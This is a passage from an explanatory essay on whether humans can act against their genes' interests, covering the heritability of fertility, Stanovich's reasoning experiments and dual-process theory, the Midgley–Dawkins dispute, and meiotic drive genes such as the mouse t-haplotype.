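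Take five couples who have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 children. The mean is 2 and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2. Now ask the ten children how many children there were in their families. One answers 1, two answer 2, three answer 3 and four answer 4, which gives an average of

(1 + 4 + 9 + 16) ÷ 10 = 3

The average couple has two children, but the average child comes from a family of three, so *S* = 3 − 2 = 1. (In general, *S* is the variance divided by the mean.) If *h*² = 0.2, then *R* = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the next generation will average 2.2 children if nothing else changes. At the same rate, a country with 1.5 children per couple would need three generations, or about ninety years, to get back to 2.1.

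A heritability of 0.2 is a realistic figure. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviewed twin and family studies from countries where birth rates had already fallen, and most of the estimates lay between 0.2 and 0.4. In a study of Danish twins, the heritability of women's family size was close to zero before birth rates fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. This makes sense if couples in earlier times had little control over births. A mild preference for children makes little difference when babies keep arriving anyway, but it can matter a great deal when couples have to decide to have one. The control over births that lets people have fewer children than would best spread their genes therefore also exposes their inherited preferences to selection.

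Collins and Page put this into the United Nations' population model, which assumed that fertility in countries with low birth rates would settle around a long-term average. They replaced that assumption with a version of the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3 and six five-year steps to a generation. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so *S* is always 1. Fertility in these countries therefore rises by 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05 every five years.

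This small effect makes a considerable difference by the end of the century. In Collins and Page's median projection, Europe's fertility rate reaches 2.46, against 1.83 in the UN-style model, and North America's reaches 2.67, against 1.85. The world rate still falls from its 2010–15 level of 2.52, but to 2.21 rather than the UN-style model's 1.82. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100, against 11.3 billion in the UN-style model. Collins and Page acknowledge that new technologies or ways of life could delay or prevent the rise in fertility.

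So far birth rates have moved the other way. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reported a rate of 1.53 for 2021 and 1.38 for 2023. At 0.05 every five years, selection would need fifteen years to make up that two-year fall. Fertility could still be heritable, since selection may be raising the birth rate slightly while other causes lower it by more. But the forecast depends mostly on the condition "if nothing else changes".

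Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, objected that the forecast's model makes fertility rise continually in countries with low birth rates, which had not happened in rich countries over the previous half-century. In surveys from 48 mostly poorer countries, they found that the number of children women had by the age of 30 had fallen over time in all but two. It had also fallen in each of 16 groups of Indian women, sorted by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but completed family size fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

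Arenberg and colleagues also showed that a high-fertility group can shrink even if its members have more than enough children to replace themselves. Suppose 1,000 women in such a group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 per cent of the daughters keep their mothers' preference for large families. There are 1,200 daughters, but only

1,200 × 0.8 = 960

stay in the group. Recruits from outside can make up some of the loss. In one of their examples, other women have 0.33 daughters each and a quarter of those daughters switch to the high-fertility group. Even then the whole population eventually shrinks by about 1.3 per cent a generation, although mothers and daughters resemble each other throughout.

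This is a good objection to any claim that inherited fertility *must* restore population growth. A co-author of the 2018 forecast, in a reply that the economist Robin Hanson published on his blog Overcoming Bias, agreed that it was a fair question whether fertility would climb back above replacement, and called for more research. But the example treats a preference for large families as something daughters keep or lose with fixed odds, which fits religion better than DNA. A daughter may leave her mother's church and never return, but if she ignores an inherited inclination towards children, she can still pass on the alleles behind it.

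Selection can also continue while a population shrinks, because an allele's success is relative to that of other versions of the same gene. Suppose that 100 women carry an allele that makes them keener on children and 100 do not. If, leaving fathers aside, the carriers have 90 daughters who also carry the allele and the others have 60 who do not, the total falls from 200 to 150, but the carriers' share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. A low birth rate is therefore not evidence that selection has stopped, and births may stay low even as such an allele spreads.

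It is hard to predict which traits would spread. Family size depends on many traits, including the wish for children, patience, religious feeling and the ability to find a partner, and Collins and Page deliberately made no assumption about which of these matter. They also cite work on 31,396 people in six countries which found that genetic effects on family size depend strongly on the environment. An allele that leads to more children in one country or decade may have no effect in another. If fashions and technologies change every twenty years, selection may keep favouring traits that were useful to the previous generation.

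A direct desire for children would probably be among the more durable traits. As long as sex produced babies anyway, a weak desire for them did little to reduce reproduction. With contraception, it reduces reproduction much more. Pinker once joked that if birth-control pills had grown on trees in the African savanna, people might have evolved to find them as frightening as venomous spiders. Selection of that sort takes many generations and works by changing who is born later. It doesn't change the desires of a woman who is taking the pill now. If she has no children, her alleles become slightly rarer, but that doesn't stop her from pursuing her career.

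## Reasoning experiments and Stanovich's programme for a robot's rebellion

Psychologists can watch people give up their first answer to a puzzle, whereas birth rates can't show whether a woman overrode an evolved desire. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, used experiments of this kind to support a theory of how people might rebel against their genes. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he accepted Dawkins's description of people as survival machines, found it horrifying, and argued that there is an "escape hatch". His "robot's rebellion" would combine knowledge of evolution with reforms in how people think, so that they could define their own goals. He agreed with critics that the word "vehicle" makes organisms sound too passive, but kept it to disturb readers into attempting those reforms.

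### Automatic and analytic thinking

Stanovich divided thinking into two kinds. The first, *the autonomous set of systems* (TASS), is a collection of separate processes that run whenever something triggers them. They let people recognise faces, keep their balance and understand speech without effort. The second, the *analytic system*, is slow and can do little at once, but it lets people reason about hypothetical or future situations.

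A Prospect review of the book gives the example of a diner who, without thinking, avoids a dish because he disliked it on his last visit. But if he hears that the restaurant has a new chef, he can work out that the dish may be better now and order it.

Suspending an automatic response in this way depends on what Stanovich calls *decoupling*, or keeping an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. He took the idea from the psychologist Alan Leslie's work on pretence. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone must not come to believe that it really is one. Stanovich said in a later Beautiful Minds interview, *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, that decoupling takes a lot of mental capacity, and conjectured that the ability to sustain it is a large part of what intelligence tests measure.

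TASS includes habits as well as evolved responses. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without thinking, though no gene specifies traffic lights.

### The leash and the Mars vehicle

Stanovich described genetic control as a leash, an image that goes back to the biologist E. O. Wilson. Under *short-leash control*, genes specify a fixed response to a particular stimulus, as they may in a bacterium. Under *long-leash control*, an animal has general goals and works out for itself how to reach them.

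To explain why some leashes are long, he borrowed a comparison from Dennett, which Blackmore summarises in a review also called *The Robot's Rebellion*. A driver sitting in a car can control it from moment to moment, but a vehicle on Mars is too far away for that. Radio signals take at least three minutes each way, so a vehicle moving at 4 centimetres a second would travel more than 14 metres between sending a picture of a ditch and receiving an order to stop. So its engineers had to give it some general goals and enough flexible intelligence to pursue them alone.

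Dawkins made this argument from delay with the Andromeda story. Stanovich added that both kinds of control operate in the same human brain. Dennett had distinguished minds that run on fixed reflexes, minds that learn from rewards, minds that test actions in imagination, and minds that also use mental tools invented by others, such as arithmetic. Stanovich and his long-time collaborator Richard West held that people have all four kinds of mind. They linked reflexes and reward learning to short-leash control, and imagination and borrowed tools to long-leash control.

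They used honeybees to show the difference this makes. A worker bee that stings an intruder dies, but her death can save relatives that carry the same genes. She has no long-term plans that her death would disrupt. If she could imagine the consequences and had a general goal of staying alive, she might decide not to sting.

The analytic system evolved too, and Over and Evans (2001), in *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, questioned the claim that its main function is to serve the person and not the genes. Stanovich and West replied that genes can specify long-leash goals only in general terms. A person can't inherit an instruction to mate with a particular partner on a particular day, but can inherit a liking for sex and satisfy it without having children. This explains how analytic thinking can serve a person at the genes' expense, but doesn't show that it usually does, since a man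 can also use careful planning to seduce as many women as possible.

### What serves the genes and what serves the person

Stanovich called behaviour *evolutionarily rational* if it serves the genes and *instrumentally rational* if it achieves the person's own goals. The two usually coincide, as when someone steps round a hole in the road and protects both herself and her genes. Stanovich and West asked readers to imagine a correlation of 0.8 between how well behaviours serve the person and how well they serve the genes, a figure they made up for illustration.

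When people's interests conflict with those of their genes, the outcome can favour either. Contraception benefits a couple but makes their genes less likely to be passed on. In the other direction, Prospect mentions the temptation to start an affair with an attractive student. A lecturer who did so might have another child but lose his job and his marriage, which he values more.

The craving for fat and sugar, a standard example in discussions of the book, is a less clear case, because people who resist a doughnut may help their genes to replicate as well as benefiting themselves.

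### Judging one's own desires

Stanovich thinks it is not enough to satisfy one's own desires instead of one's genes' "interest", because some desires are bad for the person who has them. Walter, in another review titled *The Robot's Rebellion* (2006), gives the example of an addict who wants to keep taking drugs. Stanovich's remedy is *strong evaluation*, the philosopher Charles Taylor's term for judging one's desires by higher-order desires (desires about what to desire).

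The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had argued in 1971 that only humans have such higher-order desires. He called creatures without them "wantons", because they want things but don't care what they want. A passage from one of Stanovich's later books, which the web post *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces, applies this to a smoker called John:

1. John prefers smoking to not smoking.
2. He would prefer to prefer not smoking.
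3. He then asks himself which of these two preferences matters more to him.

If John sides with his wish to be a non-smoker, he has more reason to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If he finds he cares more about smoking, the wish to stop wanting it may fade. Either way, his preferences at different levels may come to agree. Stanovich, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, calls this *rational integration*.

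Stanovich rejected the view, common among philosophers, that a person's highest-level desire is the true self. He compared examining one's desires to repairing a boat at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. The sailors can replace a rotten plank only while standing on other planks, any of which may also be rotten. John's wish to stop smoking might be sensible, but a wish to stop enjoying music might come from a puritanical upbringing that he has never questioned.

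Stanovich therefore wanted people to examine their culture as well as their appetites. He used Dawkins's word *meme* for a unit of culture copied from mind to mind, such as a belief or a fashion. A meme can spread without being true or helping its host, for example because it includes a warning against listening to critics. A person who rejects an evolved desire because of such a belief has only replaced one unexamined influence with another. In the Beautiful Minds interview he recommended being especially suspicious of beliefs acquired in childhood from parents, relatives and friends, because children take them in before they can assess them. He suggested asking whether a belief is consistent with one's other beliefs and whether any evidence could count against it.

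Sometimes the automatic response is the better one. Mark Twain's character Huckleberry Finn feels sympathy for his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but also feels guilty for helping him, because the people who raised him taught him that it was wrong. Blackmore reports that Stanovich sided with the sympathy and argued that Huck had never reflected on the beliefs behind his guilt. (She admired Stanovich's book but doubted that there is a self to do the rebelling.) Strong evaluation is a clear case of reflective override, but it can also lead a person to endorse a gut feeling.

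### Cards, a bank teller and a whale

The experiments Stanovich relied on mostly measure whether people can avoid a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle, which is a narrower ability than judging desires.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised one of the most famous reasoning experiments in 1966. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to decide which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Most people choose the A and the 3, or only the A. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a 7 with an A on its back would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 3 could break it, since the rule allows other letters to go with a 3. Typically fewer than one person in ten gets this right.

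People do much better when the rule is a familiar regulation. Stanovich and West gave several versions of the task to American university students. Only 17 of 214 students (8 per cent) solved a version about destinations. When the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, 143 of 215 (67 per cent) correctly checked the beer drinker and the underage person.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem in 1983. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". In the study, 85 per cent ranked the second of these as more probable than the first. It can't be more probable, because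 every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In a third kind of puzzle, logic and belief lead to different answers. Students are told that all mammals walk and that whales are mammals, and are asked whether it follows that whales walk. It does, but to answer correctly they have to set aside what they know about whales. This is closer to decoupling than the card problem is, because they must reason from a premise they know to be false.

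### Who gets the answers right?

Stanovich and West also compared the students' answers with their scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, which they used as a measure of cognitive ability. Of the 150 students given the Linda problem, 121 (81 per cent) made the usual mistake, and they averaged 82 points lower on the SAT than the other 29. In the card problem about destinations, students who found the right answer averaged 83 points higher than the rest. The difference was only 36 points in the beer version and 9 in a version about a shop's rule for approving large sales, and the 9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

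They explained the pattern by supposing that ability matters most when the automatic answer and the reasoned answer differ. In the beer problem the two answers are the same, so students of all abilities tend to choose the same cards. This fits the results, but other explanations could too, such as that students with high scores may have met similar puzzles before.

Critics also doubted that the usual answer to the Linda problem is a mistake. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may reasonably take the first to mean that she isn't active in it. Tversky and Kahneman had tested this by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the first statement. The error rate fell from 85 to 57 per cent, so misreading explains some of the mistakes but probably not all.

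Stanovich and West argued that if the critics' reading were the more intelligent one, more able students should have adopted it more often, but they adopted it less often. The argument is ingenious but inconclusive, because people who do well in exams may just be better at guessing what an examiner means.

Even among students in the top quarter for SAT scores, 56 per cent got the Linda problem wrong and 82 per cent failed a card problem that did not involve a familiar regulation. Students who were more willing to consider evidence against their own opinions tended to reason better, even when Stanovich and West allowed for differences in ability.

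Stanovich and colleagues later developed a battery of tests that measures 20 components of rational thinking. In the Beautiful Minds interview he gave these correlations with cognitive ability:

| Component of rational thinking | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about probability; scientific reasoning; skill with numerical probabilities; judging logic separately from belief | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Making the same choice however the options are worded; ignoring irrelevant numbers when estimating; avoiding overconfidence; evaluating informal arguments | 0.25 to 0.35 |
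| Having consistent preferences; valuing later rewards against immediate ones | Fairly low |

Even a correlation of 0.5 means ability accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores (0.5² = 0.25). The figures for reasoning about probability and science are higher than the 0.20 to 0.35 given in the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, a summary of earlier studies. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) found that *myside bias*, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments for one's own side, has very little relation to intelligence.

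The low correlation in the last row matters most for rebellion. Choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later resembles refusing a doughnut much more closely than the card problem does. If cleverness helps so little with that choice, success at logical puzzles is a poor guide to who can resist an evolved craving.

### Did the wrong answers help the genes?

The experiments provide good evidence that people can override an automatic answer. A correct answer alone doesn't prove that someone has done so, because the person may never have felt drawn to the wrong one. But in some problems that word the same choice in two ways, people were more consistent when they had to take more time or explain their choices. Group discussion also improved performance on Wason's task. We would expect these changes if reflection corrects some first impressions.

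None of this shows that the first impression served anyone's genes. Walter accepted that a taste for fat had once helped people to survive, but asked how getting the Linda problem wrong could do so. He also mentioned people who prefer an insurance policy costing $80 a month, with no deductible, to one costing $40 a month with a yearly deductible of $400. The first costs $960 a year. The second costs at most

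12 × $40 + $400 = $880

so it is cheaper even in the worst year. Someone who buys the dearer policy loses money that could have fed a child, which is bad for the person and, if anything, bad for the genes.

Stanovich and West had offered an indirect answer. In ordinary conversation, speakers usually mention details because they matter, and listeners who notice this understand other people better. A student who gives weight to Linda's politics may be using an ability that helped his ancestors cooperate. The common answer to the card problem might also come from a useful habit. If a villager suspects that a rare berry causes a rare rash, she will learn more by questioning the few people with the rash than by questioning everyone without it.

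This is plausible, but it concerns the general ability, not the mistake. Stanovich and West themselves presented the link between these wrong answers and the genes' "interests" as a conjecture. Nobody compared how many descendants were left by people who reasoned this way and by people who didn't. A student who ranks Linda's possible jobs correctly hasn't acted against his genes in any important sense.

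Walter's other complaint was that effort alone can't solve the Linda problem, because people also need to know some probability theory. Stanovich, who calls such knowledge *mindware*, came to give it more weight. In the Beautiful Minds interview he said that to succeed, people need to have learned the relevant rule as well as to notice that their first answer may be wrong. Reflection can also do harm. In a 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, people who had to analyse their reasons made worse choices than people who didn't.

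### The objection from natural frequencies

*Ending the Rationality Wars* describes a dispute between researchers who concluded from such mistakes that people are bad at reasoning about probability and evolutionary psychologists who challenged them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, along with Cosmides and Tooby, argued that many of the mistakes come from the way experimenters present the numbers. Our ancestors could count how often things happened, but they did not encounter percentages about a single case.

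Their argument is easiest to follow with a medical test. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease. The test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. A randomly chosen person tests positive. How likely is it that he has the disease? Many people say 95 per cent. The same information in *natural frequencies*, or counts of actual cases, looks like this:

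- Of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive.
- Of the other 999, about 50 also test positive.
- So 1 of about 51 people with a positive result has the disease, or roughly 2 per cent.

Cosmides and Tooby reported in 1996 that 76 per cent of participants solved a problem of this kind when it was stated in frequencies. The Linda problem also becomes easier when people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Stanovich and West replicated that finding, and in their data the difference in ability between those who answered correctly and those who did not nearly disappeared.

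The medical problem also counted against their view. Students who gave the roughly correct low answer to the percentage version had lower average ability than those who gave an answer above 90 per cent. The phrase "false positive rate" may have confused people, since the pattern partly reversed when Stanovich and West removed it. Their paper *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (1998) describes related experiments in which over 900 people chose the facts a doctor would need to tell whether a patient with a rash has a fictional disease. Abler participants were more likely to ask how often people without the disease have the rash, but no more likely to ask how common the disease is, although a doctor needs to know both. Only 13 per cent of participants chose exactly the right set.

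Evolutionary psychologists also objected to the standard of success. In *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick argued that evolved ways of thinking produce inferences that were adaptive but not necessarily logical. A rabbit that runs from every rustle is usually wrong about the fox, but it loses only a few mouthfuls of grass each time, whereas ignoring a real fox would get it killed. In *Adaptationism*, Cosmides and Tooby (2021) argued that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by methods that people developed for modern goals such as producing scientific knowledge.

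Stanovich accepted most of the findings but drew a different conclusion. People who choose a mortgage or a pension have to deal with percentages rather than counts of things they have seen, and their mistakes cost them money however well the same habits served their ancestors. He thought that evolutionary psychologists too easily treated what was good for the genes as rational for the person. According to Prospect, he also accused them of exaggerating the role of specialised mechanisms and neglecting people's general ability to learn and reason.

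Stanovich was right about the mortgage. A borrower wants a cheap loan, and it doesn't help him that his way of thinking would have worked well on the savanna. But the frequency experiments also weaken the link between these puzzles and rebellion. If people go wrong because they evolved to count events and the puzzles give them no events to count, then their wrong answers don't serve their genes either, and correcting those answers isn't rebelling against the genes.

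### Are there two kinds of thinking?

Stanovich's theory also depends on the claim that automatic and analytic thinking differ in kind. Many psychologists had proposed such a division and listed many contrasts between the two, such as fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, and old and new. Critics replied that the definitions were vague, the features often did not occur together, and a single continuous process could explain the results.

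Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, conceded part of this and kept only a few defining features. *Type 1* processes run autonomously and don't need working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while using it. *Type 2* processes need working memory and involve decoupling. Type 1 processes are often fast, but speed doesn't define them. Stanovich had already stopped recommending the popular name "System 1" because it suggests a single system. On their account, Type 1 processing produces a default answer, which reflection then changes or leaves alone.

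Later experiments cast doubt on that sequence. Thompson and colleagues (2018) discuss evidence that people can respond quickly to both an argument's logic and its believability. In some tasks the logic affects their answers even when they are asked only whether the conclusion is believable. This resembles the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour.

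The psychologist Wim De Neys took the criticism further in a 2023 article published together with replies from other researchers. He argued that there is little evidence that any type of answer requires slow thinking, since people who reach the right answer after reflection have often already given it under time pressure. On his account, fast intuitions compete, and people stop to think when two of them are about equally strong. Stanovich told Beautiful Minds that many of the field's disputes are "pseudo-disputes" with outdated versions of the theory. He welcomed De Neys's work as showing the importance of mindware, because a rule that someone has practised enough can become automatic and override a wrong answer at once.

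That reply preserves the distinction between automatic and analytic thinking, but makes it a poor guide to whether a response serves the genes or the person. A statistics teacher's trained intuition may give her the answer to the Linda problem immediately, and that intuition serves her own goals. A jealous man may spend weeks planning how to keep rivals away from his wife, and his planning may serve his genes.

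In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich also corrected the impression that he thought automatic responses were mostly bad. Counted one by one, he said, "the vast majority of outputs from System 1 are highly rational". Researchers had deliberately chosen puzzles in which the automatic answer is wrong, so their results exaggerate how often people need to override it. He now distinguishes *benign* environments, where simple cues are reliable and nobody is exploiting them, from *hostile* ones, where the cues mislead or other people arrange them for their own profit. He and West had earlier cited an Ontario lottery advertisement with the slogan "You could be the one!" for a game in which the chance of winning was 1 in 14 million. A man who buys a ticket because he can easily picture himself winning is following an automatic response that mainly benefits the lottery.

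## Do genes have interests, and do they share them?

In asking whether a response serves the genes or the person, Stanovich assumed that genes have something like an interest and that all the genes in a body share it. Midgley denied that genes could have interests at all, and geneticists have found genes that spread at the expense of others in the same body.

### Midgley against Dawkins

Midgley wrote "Gene-juggling" partly in answer to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who had drawn moral lessons from *The Selfish Gene*. She knew that Dawkins sometimes called his language metaphorical, but thought he relied on its literal sense anyway. In her view, a metaphor is safe in science only after its author has removed the parts that don't apply. Biologists who speak of a "mechanism" in the body, for instance, long ago dropped the idea that a mechanism needs an inventor. "Selfish gene" would have to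 lose the idea of a motive. Midgley argued that without a motive, Dawkins could not get from selfish genes to his remark that "we are born selfish".

She compared surviving genes to travellers who have each crossed a terrible desert. Some may have used up water that would have saved others, but that reveals nothing about their characters unless they knew they were doing so, and genes can't know anything. Their survival shows only that they were strong enough for the conditions they met.

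Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, replied angrily that he had defined selfishness by its effects and never by feelings. By his definition, an oak tree could be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than would be best for it and so shaded nearby saplings less. Selection might favour this if the saplings were its close relatives. He compared his usage to that of physicists, who say that some particles have "charm", and nobody takes them to mean that the particles are charming. He also thought that his description of people as survival machines was literally true, not a metaphor, given how biologists define the key words.

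Dawkins was right about the definition of "selfish". Midgley thought his central point was that human emotions are entirely self-interested, and *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* notes that even Andrew Brown, who was usually sympathetic to her, thought this reading was badly wrong. But her complaint about "born selfish" was fair. A gene that makes a mother care for her young is selfish in Dawkins's sense because it survives in the young she saves, but the mother is still devoted to them. Scientific American's *Selfish Genes Also Must Cooperate* reports that Dawkins later agreed the phrase was misleading. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for her impatient tone but kept her basic objections.

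Midgley also objected that genes work together in such complicated ways that no single gene governs a behaviour. Dawkins answered, as he had in the book, that calling a gene "for" something means only that it makes a difference compared with its rival allele. There could even be "a gene for reading", if another version of it prevented people from learning to read. This makes it reasonable to ask what a single gene gains or loses by its effects, but it doesn't show that all the genes in a body gain or lose together.

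### Two tests for talk of agents

Philosophers have since tried to work out when biologists may describe evolution as if somebody were pursuing a goal. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Peter Godfrey-Smith was suspicious of the habit, because people are so used to thinking about rivals and their schemes that a story about scheming genes can feel like an explanation before anyone has checked it. He preferred to describe natural selection in terms of populations, asking whether their members vary, reproduce, and pass on the differences that affect their success. Short stretches of DNA meet this standard fairly well, but long ones do worse because crossing over breaks them up.

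Samir Okasha was more willing to speak of agents. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he distinguished treating natural selection as an agent, as people do when they say that Mother Nature chooses, from treating something that evolved as an agent. He argued that an evolved thing counts as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits work towards one overall goal. A fox's teeth, hunger and fear of dogs all help it to survive and breed, so it does little harm to say that the fox is built for that. If some of its traits regularly worked against the others, there would be no single goal to attribute to it.

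The phrase "the genes' interest" also assumes that thousands of genes share one interest. They usually do, because an animal normally passes on each of its two alleles at any place on a chromosome to half of its offspring, although some genes break this rule. When the rule holds, no gene can do better than the others in the same body, and whatever helps the animal reproduce helps them all.

### Genes that enter more than half the sperm

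*Biased transmission*, or meiotic drive, occurs when a gene gets into more than half of an animal's working sperm or eggs. The best-known case is the *t-haplotype* of the house mouse, a large block of linked genes on chromosome 17 that geneticists have studied since 1927. Several sections of the block are reversed compared with the normal chromosome, which stops crossing over from splitting the block up.

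A male with one copy of the *t*-haplotype makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. Products of the *t*-haplotype interfere with the control of the developing sperm's tails, and another product, which stays inside the sperm that carry the *t*-haplotype, partly repairs the damage. Sperm without the *t*-haplotype swim badly. According to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026), 90 to 100 per cent of such a male's offspring inherit the *t*-haplotype. Females pass it on to the usual half of their offspring.

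Mice that inherit two copies of the block die or are sterile, depending on the variant. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that when both parents carried a lethal variant, litters fell from seven pups to four because embryos died in the womb. We should expect about four, because if the father passes the block to 90 per cent of embryos and the mother to 50 per cent, 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent get two copies and die, which leaves 7 × 0.55 = 3.85 pups.

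Carrier males are also at a disadvantage when a female mates with more than one male. According to *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice*, they sire a very small share of the pups when they compete with normal males, probably because their own sperm are only partly repaired. These disadvantages keep the *t*-haplotype from spreading through the whole population. Presgraves and colleagues put the share of mice carrying it at between zero and about 30 per cent, depending on the population.

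A short calculation shows how a gene can spread while harming every animal that has it. Suppose that a population is steady, so an ordinary animal leaves two offspring on average. While a gene is rare, nearly every carrier has one copy and a mate with none. Let *s* be the fraction of fitness that carriers lose and *k* the chance that each of their offspring inherits the gene, and suppose that the bias acts in both sexes. A carrier leaves 2(1 − *s*) offspring, so one copy of the gene becomes, on average,

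2*k*(1 − *s*)

copies in the next generation. The gene spreads if this is greater than 1. A harmless gene with ordinary inheritance has *k* = 0.5 and *s* = 0, which gives exactly 1. With *k* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, the result is

2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26

The gene becomes 26 per cent more common every generation, and about ten times as common in ten generations, even though each carrier leaves 30 per cent fewer offspring than animals without it. With a bias this strong, the gene would spread as long as the reduction in offspring was below 44 per cent.

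The formula needs a small change for the *t*-haplotype, because its bias acts only in males. Half of its copies are in males, which pass it to a fraction *k* of their offspring, and half are in females, which pass it to 0.5. If it reduces fitness equally in both sexes, one copy becomes (*k* + 0.5)(1 − *s*) copies. With the same figures as before, that is 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, so the gene would slowly die out. The real *t*-haplotype can spread while rare because carriers of a lethal variant seldom mate with each other, and so lose few pups. As the variant becomes more common, carriers mate with each other more often and lose more pups.

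Biologists have used such genes to defend Dawkins's way of looking at evolution, and Presgraves and colleagues think the genes lend legitimacy to it. The science writer Philip Ball (2016) found this defence bizarre, because Dawkins's metaphor is supposed to explain how organisms become well adapted, and these genes make them less so. He also thought it absurd to suppose that genes have a "true" selfish character that is usually hidden. We can't infer from the *t*-haplotype what the genes that build a mouse's liver are like. But counting gene copies does explain why the *t*-haplotype persists, whereas anyone who counted only the mouse's offspring would expect it to vanish.

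### The parliament of genes

If cheats of this kind can spread, why do animals work as well as they do? The biologist Egbert Leigh offered an answer in 1971. A cheat harms most of the other genes in the body, so those genes gain from any mutation among them that suppresses it. They also vastly outnumber the cheat. Leigh called this a "parliament of genes", although the suppression comes from natural selection rather than voting or bargaining.

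The cheat with *k* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3 gives no benefit to a gene on a different chromosome of the same animal, because half of the offspring inherit that gene as usual. But the animal has fewer offspring, so the gene leaves 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 copies instead of the one it would have left without the cheat. If a mutation in this gene silences the cheat but itself reduces the number of offspring by 5 per cent, the mutated gene leaves 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 copies, so it spreads wherever the cheat is common. Nearly every gene outside the cheat is in the same position, and a suppressor could arise from many of them.

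Something like this happened in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. A gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* disrupts the development of sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80 per cent of an affected male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this skew because *Nmy*, a gene on another chromosome, silences *Dox*. Presgraves and colleagues describe *Nmy* as an altered copy of *Dox*. *Nmy* produces small pieces of RNA that block the messenger RNA cells would use to make the *Dox* protein.

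Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, used mathematical models and computer simulations to test how generally Leigh's answer holds. They studied genes that gain by shifting a trait away from the value best for the organism's reproduction, as *Dox* does with the ratio of sons to daughters. In their basic model, such a gene spreads under the same condition as above, 2*k*(1 − *s*) > 1, though they used other symbols. A suppressor then spreads if it reduces the organism's reproduction less than the distortion does. A gene that distorts the trait only slightly may therefore survive, but it does little harm. A gene that distorts the trait strongly leads to the spread of a suppressor, usually sooner than a weaker one would.

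Cheating genes also tend to evolve in a way that leads to their suppression. A version that distorts the trait slightly more will often gain more copies than a milder version and replace it. This continues until the harm is large enough for genes that suppress them to spread.

Scott and West then let new cheats and new suppressors keep appearing across the genome. What mattered most was θ, the share of the genome that would gain from a given distortion. Suppose that each cheat distorts a trait by an amount *d* that is large enough to make suppression worthwhile, and that cheats and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene. The average distortion over a long period is then about

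*d* × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

The fraction is small when few genes can produce cheats and many can produce suppressors. Scott and West estimated that, in women, about 4 per cent of genes would gain from a surplus of daughters. If *d* = 0.6 on some scale, the average distortion is 0.6 × 0.04 ÷ 0.96 = 0.025. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate does not change this result, because both raise the supply of cheats and suppressors equally.

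This is good support for Leigh, but it comes from models, and it depends on suppressors being able to arise and reducing fitness only slightly. It also leaves out genes that gain only by disabling rival sperm. The *t*-haplotype seems to be one of these, and no suppressor has eliminated it in an estimated 1.5 million to 3 million years. *Ancient gene drives* calls the long survival of such genes a paradox, since suppression or the harm they do to their carriers should have eliminated them. Presgraves and colleagues suspect that biased transmission is more common than anyone has noticed, because it is hard to detect when weak or already suppressed.

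Still, the *t*-haplotype, which disables rival sperm, shares the other genes' "interest" in nearly everything the mouse does. Like them, it spreads faster if the mouse is healthy, finds food and mates often.

### Whose interest does a rebel oppose?

Midgley argued that if a gene could plan, it would have to consider the interests of all the other genes it depends on, then those of the whole species and even the ecosystem. Genes do depend on each other, but dependence alone doesn't give them a common interest. The *t*-haplotype needs thousands of other genes to build a mouse, yet it spreads by crippling sperm that don't carry it. Genes share an interest to the extent that the same events multiply them. For most genes in one body, those events are reproduction by the animal or its relatives.

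Scott and West define the "individual" as the majority interest within the genome. We can likewise read "the genes' interest" as whatever most of the genome would gain from. This is approximate, but the approximation hardly matters for the standard examples of rebellion. If the surgeon has no children and doesn't help her relatives to have more, she passes on no copies of any of her genes, including a cheating gene with a 90 per cent chance of entering each egg.

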